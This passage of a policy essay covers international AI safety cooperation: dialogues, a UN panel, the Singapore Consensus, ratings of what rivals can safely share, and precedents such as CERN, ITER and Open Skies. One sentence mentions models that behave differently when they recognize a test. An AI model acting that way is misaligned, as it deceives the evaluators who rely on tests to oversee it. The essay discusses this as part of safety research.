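The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese scientists, who issue joint statements. Diplomats call such meetings track-II dialogues. Participants do not negotiate for their governments, so they can speak frankly. Bucknall and colleagues note that participants at a meeting in Venice proposed cooperating on research into verification, which means checking whether claims about an AI system are true and whether promises about its development are kept. These talks show that scientists from rival countries can agree on a sensitive subject, but governments can ignore their agreements.

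The UN's scientific panel has more official standing. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026, according to Minkara at the United Nations Information Center in Washington. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favor.

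The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed on 1 July. Announcing it, the United Nations (2026) emphasized the panel's warning that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The report had an immediate official audience because the UN invited all 193 member states to Geneva that summer for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

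China also has its own series of assessments. Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance wrote the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which they present as a public good for the international community. Several assessments can correct each other's mistakes. But if each government cites only the one it likes, the assessments will not give rivals the common view of the danger that the race models in the previous section assume.

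*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from people who build AI models, was published on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems.

At launch the letter had 1,134 signatures from employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324 and named Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. The signers argue that no company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international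 coordination to pace automated research*. They do not ask for a stop or a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in the terms that economic theory uses for shared risks.

The letter is useful evidence because the signers know what their employers are building, and many of them would lose money if development slowed. It's weaker as evidence about cooperation between countries, because the companies named at launch are all American and the signers address only the US government. The signers also don't specify which tools they want, and Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Presumably they would need verification methods above all, since a company that slows down will want to know that its competitors have slowed down too.

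### Capability spillover

Suppose one country's best AI system scores 100 on a capability test and a rival's scores 80. A new safety method also adds 10 points to any system that uses it. If both countries adopt it, both systems become more powerful and the gap stays at 20. If the leader was already using the method and then shares it, only the rival improves and the gap falls to 10. Bucknall and colleagues treat more powerful AI in general and a smaller lead as separate risks. A government might accept one and refuse the other, depending on which worries it more.

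Capability spillover can happen in several ways. A safety method can itself improve performance, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It can also make a system reliable enough to sell, which brings the developer more money and users. Testing can cause spillover too, because a developer can build the testers' best instructions into its products.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that worries about reliability and security are holding back the use of AI agents, so research on these problems promotes innovation as well as safety. This is probably right, and it is a good argument for getting companies to pay for the research. But a government that wants to slow a rival's use of AI agents could see this spillover as a reason not to share the results.

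A rough way to judge spillover is to ask whether a developer with no interest in safety would want the result. Such a developer would have little use for a filter that removes weapons information from training data, and none for a system that screens DNA orders, but would very much want a method that stops agents from making mistakes in long tasks. Tools that find software vulnerabilities are harder to classify, because they help defenders repair systems and can help attackers break in. The Singapore agenda includes all of these, so a country can't sensibly decide to share or withhold "AI safety research" as a whole.

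Keeping a method secret does not always remove the risk. Bucknall and colleagues point out that if research would greatly advance a dangerous ability, that might be a reason for a country not to do it at all, even on its own.

### Four areas and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas in which cooperation had begun or had prominent supporters: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They rated each area on the two forms of capability spillover, the exposure of other secrets, and the opportunity for a partner to do deliberate harm.

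| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances a rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

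**Verification.** Suppose two countries promise not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. A verification method would let each confirm how much the other had used. It would not improve anyone's model, and the countries could agree beforehand on exactly what it would reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

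Methods for checking compliance still carry some risk. An inspector who visits a data center to count chips may also see how its security works. Methods that rely on special hardware may require the partners to discuss their chip designs. One side could also hide a flaw in the method that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws, which makes them harder to hide.

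Verification is also at an early stage. Mathematical proofs that software meets its specification have existed for decades, but they do not yet work for language models or complex agents. Proposals for checking the use of AI chips are new and would have to withstand physical tampering. Governments therefore cannot rely on such methods yet, but they have a reason to begin joint work early, because both sides are more likely to trust a method they designed together.

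**Protocols** are written procedures and agreed best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules on who must report what to whom. They mostly record what the parties already know, so sharing them reveals little. Countries can even agree on how well a developer should protect model weights without describing anyone's actual defenses. International encryption standards work this way, since each country builds its own secure system.

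Bucknall and colleagues also put joint scientific reviews in the category of cooperation they consider safest. One example is the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, which scientists from many countries wrote together.

The main danger with protocols is that governments and companies try to get standards that suit them. Bucknall and colleagues cite international telecommunications standards that Chinese organizations largely pushed through and that China can then apply to foreign companies on its territory. They regard this as an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

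**Infrastructure** includes the computers and software that researchers use to study AI safety. With a shared computing cluster, the most ambitious example, a partner could misuse the chips, and connecting the cluster to existing national systems could expose how those systems work. Shared software is less risky. The British program Inspect and the Singaporean program Moonshot help testers run evaluations, and Bucknall and colleagues think tools of this kind probably do not expose sensitive information. The two "moderate" ratings therefore fit shared hardware much better than shared software.

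**Evaluations.** A joint test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks requires experts in cyberattacks, and security agencies do not want to share that expertise with a rival. The tests and the testers' methods could also help the rival build a stronger model. The partners can reduce these risks by choosing less sensitive subjects. Early trials suggest they could also run tests inside a secure computing environment that keeps the questions private. Research on why tests give misleading results, for instance because a model saw the questions in training, carries less risk than a joint test of a new model.

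Verification and protocols get better ratings because the parties can decide in advance what they will disclose. Bucknall and colleagues use training data as an example. Confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset only tests a claim the developer has already made. Finding out what data an unknown model was trained on is an evaluation, and nobody can be sure beforehand what it will uncover. Partners who share infrastructure cannot be sure what someone will use it for.

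The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues for its list of promising areas, but the list includes certain risk evaluations, which they consider harder to share than verification or protocols. The two positions are compatible if the Consensus is referring to tests on harmless subjects. But it also gives high priority to harder tests of cyberattack ability and to studies of how much AI helps people make weapons. The exposure of secrets is most serious in those evaluations.

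### How far to trust the ratings

Bucknall and colleagues reached these ratings by argument. They did not survey officials or measure what happened in past projects, and they do not define where "minimal" ends and "moderate" begins. They rated no area above moderate. This partly reflects how they chose the areas, since people rarely call for rivals to share the most dangerous work.

They also decided not to assess benefits, so a government needs more than the table to choose between areas of cooperation. Protocols carry the least risk, but they may also bring the least benefit. For example, agreeing on a definition of an AI incident does not by itself prevent incidents. Working together on evaluations is riskier, but it might reveal a dangerous ability that either country would have missed alone.

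The table's largest gap is that it does not rate research on making models do what their developers intend. The third premise of the argument for pooling depends heavily on this research. Governments would have to judge each technique separately, because some, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make models more powerful.

All 22 authors gave affiliations outside China, mostly in Britain and North America. Experts in Beijing might rate the risks differently. For example, China has fewer advanced chips and might welcome a shared cluster, but it might also worry more about inspectors in its data centers. Ratings of what rivals can safely share would be more convincing if people from both sides had made them.

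### Who took part

Several people worked on more than one of these documents. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and co-wrote the four-area study. Ben Bucknall led a chapter of the 2026 report and contributed to that year's Singapore Consensus. Sören Mindermann advised Bengio on the report, was a lead writer of the Consensus and co-wrote the four-area study. These are sensible choices, since few people know both the technology and the politics, but they mean that the three works should not be counted as three independent opinions when they agree.

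Participation from the two leading countries is uneven. China nominated an expert to the 2026 report's advisory panel, but the US government did not, although it had backed the first edition. American researchers were still well represented among the 2026 report's writers. The companies that reviewed the report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no leading Chinese developer.

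The Singapore process was more successful at involving companies. Its 2026 contributors include employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions. British, Japanese, Korean and EU officials also contributed, but the list of affiliations includes no American government body.

Who took part also affected what these groups were likely to conclude. Someone who thinks AI safety cooperation helps China has little reason to spend two days in Singapore drafting a common research agenda. Broad agreement among the participants is good evidence that specialists from many countries see similar technical problems, but it doesn't measure how many specialists would object to sharing the solutions.

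Countries sometimes refuse to join international AI efforts for reasons other than opposition to shared research. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports that both countries declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. Yet Britain continued to support the International AI Safety Report and later signed the Paris Call. The American vote against the UN panel is harder to attribute to fear of leaks, because a panel that reviews evidence for a public report has few secrets to leak. The United States may not want the UN to decide which AI risks get attention.

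### Whether agreement led to joint work

Some of the best-known joint projects came before the first Singapore meeting in April 2025, so the priorities agreed there cannot have caused them. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024, and the Network held a pilot test the same year using Inspect and Moonshot.

A year after that meeting, the 2026 edition was still urging leaders to agree on sharing information and collaborating on research. Its stated hope of guiding funding is modest. The companion report on AI agents is a more concrete result, because it compares information that developers supplied about their own safety practices with rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. Bucknall and colleagues would class this as work on protocols.

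The list might have an influence that is difficult to see. Research funders in Seoul and Ottawa could both use it to choose projects without ever contacting each other. This coordination would be useful because it could stop them from paying for the same work twice. But it would not show that countries can run a shared program, and neither funder would have to give the other's staff access to anything.

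### The security objection

Critics of cooperation doubt that the benefits will last. According to Tech.co, US Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris summit that partnering with "authoritarian" regimes "never pays off in the long term". His claim is about such governments in general, so the ratings of particular research areas do not settle it. A partner that intends to cheat could take what is useful from even a low-risk project and leave.

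Earlier commercial ties give the critics some support. Bucknall and colleagues describe how American companies set up joint ventures in China to reach its market and hire its engineers, and how these ventures significantly boosted Chinese technology, particularly in semiconductors. Microsoft opened a research institute in China in 1998, whose first head later founded a leading Chinese AI company. The same institute produced a method in 2015 that greatly advanced deep learning around the world, so the United States gained as well. None of this was safety research, but a joint safety project would also move knowledge and trained people between the two countries.

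Countries also cannot take back knowledge once they have shared it. Bucknall and colleagues observe that precautions that seem sufficient today may look inadequate once a technology becomes important to national security, as happened with nuclear research. A testing method that seems harmless in 2026 might help a rival train a much stronger model in 2028. Governments have already changed their minds quickly about AI. Fortune reported that in 2026 Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. A government with that power could presumably also stop foreign scientists from testing a model.

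Existing safeguards examine the partner more than the technology. Universities ask researchers to check whether a foreign partner has military links or appears on a sanctions list, and American companies must report certain foreign investments. These checks would not reveal that a particular way of questioning a model could improve a competitor's product. The table of four areas is a first attempt to fill that gap, and it is more useful to governments that distrust their partners.

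Distrust is also a stronger objection to some projects than to others. It is a strong reason not to give a rival's staff access to an unreleased model, but a weaker reason to avoid verification research, which is meant to let countries check promises they would not otherwise believe. The critics can still reply that verification is worth little until there is an agreement to verify, and that a rival may negotiate for years to gain time.

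The Trump administration has not applied the objection to everything. Scott Bessent's plan for talks with China included both warnings about safety problems and methods for testing advanced systems. The warnings resemble the incident protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rate as least risky, but they see a moderate risk of exposing secrets in the area that includes testing methods. The administration was therefore prepared to discuss something more sensitive with Beijing than anything it would have had to reveal to the UN panel.

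## Lessons from earlier joint projects

Countries have pooled research before, sometimes with military rivals. CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project spread the cost of machines that one country would struggle to afford, and they are the nearest precedents for a joint AI laboratory. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated to prevent accidents with nuclear weapons and to check what the other side was doing with them. Those cases are better evidence of whether rivals can share safety knowledge.

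### CERN

After the Second World War, physicists including Niels Bohr lobbied European governments for an international laboratory, according to the London policy institute Chatham House. Particle accelerators had become too expensive for most European countries to build alone. Twelve states founded the laboratory, CERN, in 1954. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so governments put few secrets at risk by joining.

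CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to national income. In 2022 Germany paid about 20% of the total, the United Kingdom 14% and France 13%. Each of the 25 members (23 when Chatham House described the system) sends two delegates to the council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has only one vote. The council tries to get close to unanimity, but a simple majority settles most questions, so Germany can lose a vote to countries that pay far less. About half of CERN's budget goes to companies in member states, so Germany gets some of its money back.

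The United States has never been a member of CERN. In 1997 it promised $531 million toward the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, but got no vote on the council. It accepted this junior role because it had no better machine at home. Congress had canceled a larger collider in Texas in 1993, after spending about $2 billion. American AI companies, by contrast, already have better systems than their foreign competitors.

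More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent about a decade designing and building CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which physicists used to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN's most valuable product is probably the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented there in 1989. The laboratory later gave the Web away, and countries that had never paid CERN anything benefited as much as its members.

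CERN has also had to assess a possible danger to the whole world, because some people feared that its Large Hadron Collider could create black holes or other destructive objects. Scientists commissioned by CERN studied the risk in 2003 and 2008 and concluded that there was no danger. They had unusually good evidence, since cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. There is no comparable evidence from nature for assessing a new AI model.

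The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CERN then let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in 2024. It could do this fairly easily because Russia was not a member and the collider could run without Russia.

### The International Space Station

Russia was much harder to replace on the International Space Station. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European countries signed the main agreement in 1998. Each space agency mostly builds and operates its own parts, and the partners trade services such as launches instead of paying into one budget. The station has cost more than $100 billion, most of it American money. The partners try to decide by consensus, and NASA coordinates the whole program.

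Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station as an example of rivals combining their expertise. Russia had long experience of keeping crews in orbit but was short of money when it joined in 1993. The United States wanted that experience, and it also wanted Russian rocket engineers to have civilian jobs so that they wouldn't sell their skills to countries trying to build missiles.

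Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000. From 2011 to 2020, American astronauts could reach it only on Russian rockets. The United States supplies most of the station's electricity and Russia supplies much of the propulsion that keeps it in orbit, so neither could easily leave, and both stayed after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

In 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from working with the Chinese government without special permission, because it feared spying and the loss of technology. China has since built its own space station. Keeping a capable rival out of a joint project may protect some secrets, but it doesn't necessarily stop the rival from developing the technology itself.

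### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor being built in southern France to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, can work on an industrial scale. The target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, according to ITER (2024). Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to Ronald Reagan in 1985. The members are now China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. As host, Europe pays almost half of the construction cost, and the other six members split the rest equally, at about 9% each. A council of the members oversees the project.

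The members contribute little money and instead deliver components and buildings, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. This arrangement lets each government spend its share at home and teach its own companies how to make fusion equipment, but it also complicates the work. Europe is making five of the nine steel sectors that will form the chamber for the hot fuel, and South Korea is making the other four. South Korea originally had two, but took over two of Europe's in 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The total cost is hard to state because every member makes its parts at its own prices.

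ITER is years behind schedule. The first plan was to produce plasma, the superheated gas in which fusion happens, in 2018. In 2016 the project's council moved that date to 2025, and in 2024 its managers replaced the whole schedule.

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, as a brief low-energy test | 2034, with a more complete machine |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 |
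| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for the 500-megawatt target | 2035 | 2039 |

Bucknall and colleagues say that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it. The nine-year figure is the gap between 2025 and 2034, but the test planned for 2025 would have had little scientific value. The 2024 plan puts the more important milestones three or four years later than the previous plan did. It also adds €5bn to the cost, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

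ITER attributes its delays to the pandemic, components that were harder to make than expected, quality problems that required repairs, and optimistic planning. The French nuclear regulator also briefly halted assembly in 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding. Having seven partners can explain only some of the delay. The machine has nearly ten times the volume of any existing one of its type, so a single country would probably have been late too.

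Work has gone better since. ITER (2025) described the project as somewhat ahead of schedule and below planned spending for 2024 and 2025. Workers lowered the sixth of nine modules into place in July 2026, almost six months early. They installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and the last two should follow by mid-2027. But the work is early only by the 2024 plan, which the managers wrote after the previous one had failed.

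ITER's council has been slow to agree on funding. Barabaschi (2025), ITER's director-general, reported that the council had broadly approved the new schedule but had approved costs only to the end of 2028, and that those costs still needed the consent of member governments. By June 2026, the council was expressing appreciation for the project's progress, according to ITER's account of the meeting (ITER, 2026).

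Russia is still a full member of ITER, despite EU sanctions. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes Europe's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology as a dilemma for Brussels. The Efremov Institute, which belongs to the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, built switching equipment for ITER's magnets, and its specialists are due to get it working on site between early 2027 and 2031. The institute's deputy director said that sanctions had made the agreement slow and difficult to negotiate, according to the Russian trade site RusCable.

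Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, says that Russia never considered leaving ITER, as Tatyana Yuryeva reports in *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%*. Russia has a good reason to stay. The director of its ITER office told RusCable that Russian engineers will use what they learn in France on Russian fusion projects. ITER needs the equipment those engineers built, so European governments that want to isolate Russia are helping to train them.

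### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in NATO countries. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because an unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. In December 1962, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan.

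This sharing took place without a joint project, a common budget, a committee or a Soviet promise in return. Its effect is hard to measure because Soviet engineers developed their own controls and might have done so anyway.

Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs" for the locks. The evidence in Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) fits a more modest claim, that Americans told the Soviets what the locks did and why they were useful. The difference matters for AI because a developer can tell a rival that a certain kind of safeguard works without handing over the code.

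Ding, a political scientist, asks why the United States managed to share nuclear safety technology with some countries and not with others. He argues that sharing depends on whether the technology can be shared safely, as well as on the will to help. Competent engineers can build their own version of a simple device once they understand the idea. A complex device requires tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and can't easily write down. Passing it on takes long contact between experts, and each conversation could reveal something about the weapon itself. Scientists who already know and trust each other are better at giving useful help without revealing sensitive details about the weapon.

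He compares four recipients.

- **The Soviet Union in the 1960s.** The early locks were simple, so Americans could explain them without giving away weapon designs.
- **Russia after the Cold War.** The technology was more complex, but American and Russian weapons scientists had built up working relationships and cooperated closely on nuclear security.
- **China in the 1990s.** Chinese scientists were interested in the locks, which had by then become much more sophisticated. Washington did not share them, and exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories collapsed amid accusations of Chinese spying.
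- **Pakistan after 2001.** The United States paid for equipment and training to guard nuclear sites but held back its most advanced locks. Pakistani officials also worried that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

The comparison between the Soviet Union and China best supports Ding's argument. The Soviet Union was the more dangerous enemy, yet it got the help. If hostility alone decided these cases, China would have got it instead. The Russian case is less convincing because Russia in the 1990s was poor, fairly friendly to Washington and at risk of losing control of its nuclear material. Those facts could explain the cooperation without trust between scientists.

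Ding's argument suggests that a government with a new AI safety method should ask how much a rival would need to see in order to use it. A warning that models behave differently when they recognize a test fits in one sentence, but teaching a rival to monitor its most advanced agents might take months of work on real systems. Ding's cases involve weapons and don't cover software, where a developer can put a complex method into a program and send it to anyone. This reduces the need for contact but gives the recipient the whole method to study.

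RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from the locks. Because technical help could also improve Chinese AI, it suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting instead. It also says that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. These recommendations are in some tension, because experts who discuss only protocols and reporting will not get to know each other's technical work, and in Ding's account the hardest cases depended on that familiarity.

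Contact can also end after years of effort. China and the United States began nuclear cooperation after their political opening in the early 1970s. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, China was a latecomer that wanted to learn, and the United States wanted to resume work that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. The two countries later jointly opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing. Ten years on, strategic competition has "derailed official engagement", according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met at the center in July 2026, but their governments no longer work together there.

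### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because the two sides disagreed about how to measure explosions on each other's territory. Estimates from distant earthquake sensors were uncertain, since the same explosion produces stronger signals in some kinds of rock than in others.

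The Joint Verification Experiment was an attempt to settle the argument over how to measure nuclear explosions by trying out the methods. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The method Washington preferred used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was.

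Each country provided a bomb, a test site and its own experts, and each could have stopped the experiment at any point. Measurements so close to a bomb could have revealed details of its design, so the two sides agreed on the equipment and on what it would record. In 1990 they signed a detailed verification protocol, and the treaty came into force that December. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control.

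The experiment is a better model for AI than a shared laboratory in one respect. The partners needed one number and could design the work to produce that number and little else, without having to trust each other or develop anything together. Verification research on computing power has a similar aim. But the governments had already agreed on the 150-kiloton limit when their scientists began, and there is no such limit for AI training.

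### Open Skies

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviets rejected the idea as spying. In 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, NATO members and former Soviet-bloc countries signed the Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002.

The treaty allowed members to fly unarmed aircraft with agreed types of sensor over each other's whole territory. Ordinary cameras could distinguish objects about 30 centimeters apart, which was enough to recognize a tank but less detailed than images from the best spy satellites. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the country under observation could also inspect the aircraft before takeoff to make sure that it carried only approved equipment, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself. Members paid for their own flights and could get copies of images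 from other countries' flights, which was especially useful to members without satellites.

Members of the Open Skies Treaty carried out more than 1,500 observation flights. The United States left in November 2020, after accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia. Russia left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. The treaty is still in force among the remaining members, but it no longer covers the United States and Russia, whose rivalry inspired it.

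Under the Open Skies Treaty, rival countries flew observation flights within agreed limits for nearly two decades, and the cameras worked as they should. But a government can leave even a technically sound arrangement when relations get worse.

### How AI differs

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. AI has two rows because governments could share safety research without building frontier AI together.

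| Case | Commercial value | Secrecy | Speed of change | Cost | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Low | Low | Slow | Very high | Easy, since results are public |
| Space station | Moderate | Moderate | Slow | Very high | Easy, since crews share the station |
| ITER | Low now, perhaps high later | Low to moderate | Slow | Very high | Fairly easy, since the parts have to work together |
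| Nuclear locks | None | Low for the idea, high for the weapon | Slow | Low | Hard |
| Joint Verification Experiment | None | High | Slow | Moderate | Fairly easy with agreed equipment |
| Open Skies | Low | Moderate | Slow | Low | Easy, since hosts inspect the aircraft |
| AI safety research | Low to high | Low to high | Fast | Low to high | Hard to tell whether a rival uses a method |
| Frontier AI development | Very high | High | Very fast | Very high | Hard |

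Speed is the most obvious difference. ITER's managers have said publicly since October 2020 that the 2025 date was out of reach, but they did not present a new plan until June 2024. Several generations of AI models can appear in that time. But an AI project would not have to be as slow as a reactor. Chatham House points out that an AI computing center can grow by adding chips and servers, whereas a collider or a reactor is useless until it is complete.

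Commercial value may be a bigger problem. No company sold the results of the search for the Higgs boson, and explaining how a nuclear lock worked would not have lost anyone customers. Governments also controlled most of the important knowledge in these cases, while companies now control much of the important knowledge about AI. If two governments agreed to share a safety method that a company owned, they would have to pay the company for it or force it to cooperate.

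AI safety research is more like the nuclear locks than like CERN, in that a country sharing it often can't see whether a rival uses it. McNaughton's speech was still worthwhile, because the United States lost almost nothing by giving it even if the Soviets ignored it. The same reasoning supports sharing AI safety advice that is easy to give and reveals little, but not methods that would also greatly improve AI capabilities.

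### The projects people forget

People who write about AI cooperation tend to cite past projects that worked. Bucknall and colleagues say they took their historical examples from the literature on AI safety cooperation. Many writers in that field want more cooperation, so they have reason to cite successes like the Joint Verification Experiment rather than talks that failed.

Studying only successful projects can make a useless feature look like the reason they succeeded. Suppose rival countries attempted 20 joint projects, the scientists on both sides were friends in all 20, and four of the projects succeeded. Someone who studies only those four will find friendship every time and may conclude that it makes projects succeed, even though the scientists were also friends in the 16 that failed.

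Governments also select projects in a less visible way, by usually proposing joint work where they expect little risk and never starting most of the projects that look dangerous. A good record among the projects they did start is therefore weak evidence of how a riskier one would turn out. If no joint nuclear experiment leaked secrets, that might be because officials rejected the ones that would have.

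In the 1960s, Britain built the first stage of Europe's first joint rocket, France the second and West Germany the third. The British stage worked well, but the complete rocket never put a satellite into orbit. Europeans then tried again with Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and became a commercial success. France paid most of the cost of Ariane, and its space agency managed the work. The two rockets had the same goal and many of the same partners, so comparing them suggests that a joint project needs somebody in charge of the whole machine, especially when each country builds a piece of it.

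After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN could suspend it, but the space station and ITER kept it as a partner. The projects differed in Russia's formal status and in how much they needed its contribution. A partner that supplies an essential part is hard to remove, even when the other members want to. This dependence makes a project more durable, but it also reduces the members' power to punish bad behavior. Governments that plan to share AI infrastructure with a rival should decide beforehand whether they want to be able to continue without the rival.

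The case for agreeing in advance on what a partner will see is reasonable but less certain. Eisenhower's proposal had no carefully limited sensors and failed, while the 1992 treaty had them and succeeded for a time. But the Cold War had ended in between, which might explain the change just as well. Ding's lesson about simple and complex technology is better supported because he looked at refusals as well as successes. Still, he studied only four recipients, and the United States was the provider every time.

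The selection problem affects discouraging lessons least. If the remembered projects are unusually successful, a weakness that appears even among them is probably at least as common among the rest. Open Skies lost its two most important members. ITER has taken decades, and its main experiments are still years away. Russia had joined the space station, ITER and Open Skies and had observer status at CERN, but it still invaded Ukraine. The historical record gives little reason to expect that working together will turn rivals into friends, so an argument for joint AI safety research should rest on what the research itself would achieve.

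## How much safety research already crosses borders

Researchers in rival countries can work together without a treaty. American and Chinese scientists, for example, already write AI safety papers together when one has expertise the other needs. A new government program would add less if they already do a lot of this.

China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American authors on AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues. It was still first in 2022, the last year they included, because their data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. But most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

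### Counting joint papers

These figures come from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). AI safety research has no standard definition, so ETO defined it as research on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions.

ETO's staff labeled a sample of articles by hand. They then wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked a paper as safety research. ETO used these rules to label a much larger set of papers, then trained a model on that set to classify every English-language AI article in its collection. The model makes mistakes, so ETO calls its numbers estimates.

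The definition is deliberately broad. It covers papers on bias, on explaining a model's decisions, on helping an image classifier cope with blurry photographs, and on keeping a powerful model under human control. It excludes most policy papers.

A paper is joint if its authors work at institutions in different countries. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the joint-paper data, a paper with authors in Boston, Oxford and Beijing would count once for each of the three pairs of countries, so adding up the pairs overstates the number of joint papers. ETO drops any pair with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year because errors could account for such small numbers. The data also miss many papers in Chinese.

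About 45,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. American institutions contributed to 30% of them (about 13,500), European ones to 18% and Chinese ones to 12% (about 5,400). Among the most cited tenth, the American share was 44%, the Chinese share 18% and the European share 17%.

China's position as the leading partner depends on the broad definition. *Whose fairness?* (2026), which covers only research on bias in AI, counts 29 papers that American authors wrote with British colleagues, 17 with Canadians, 14 with Germans and 13 with Chinese. Those 13 made up about 3% of the 389 papers with American authors and 22% of the 60 with Chinese authors. The ranking might change again if the count were limited to research on controlling frontier models.

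### Is joint work declining?

Even simple counts disagree about whether American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together in 2021 than in 2020. ETO found an increase of about 3%, while Stanford's count fell from above 10,000 to about 9,660, as Feng reports in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*. A difference of a few percent between two years is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

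More recent figures are available for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, Knight counted 141 papers that American and Chinese laboratories had written together, compared with 134 out of 4,497 in 2024. The number rose slightly, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Knight also found that 106 Chinese papers featured Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta lets anyone download, so research can evidently cross borders without joint authorship.

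A more careful approach is to compare the number of joint papers with the number we would expect. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) does this for almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. It uses each country's total number of joint papers and partner countries to calculate how many papers each pair of countries would write together if researchers otherwise chose partners at random. The United States and China wrote more papers together over time, but they fell further below the expected number.

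This is consistent with China being America's largest partner. Suppose Americans write 100 papers with foreign co-authors, and we would expect 50 to include a Chinese author because China is so large. If only 30 do, China can still be the largest partner. Britain might account for only 20 and still be a much closer partner, because we would have expected 10.

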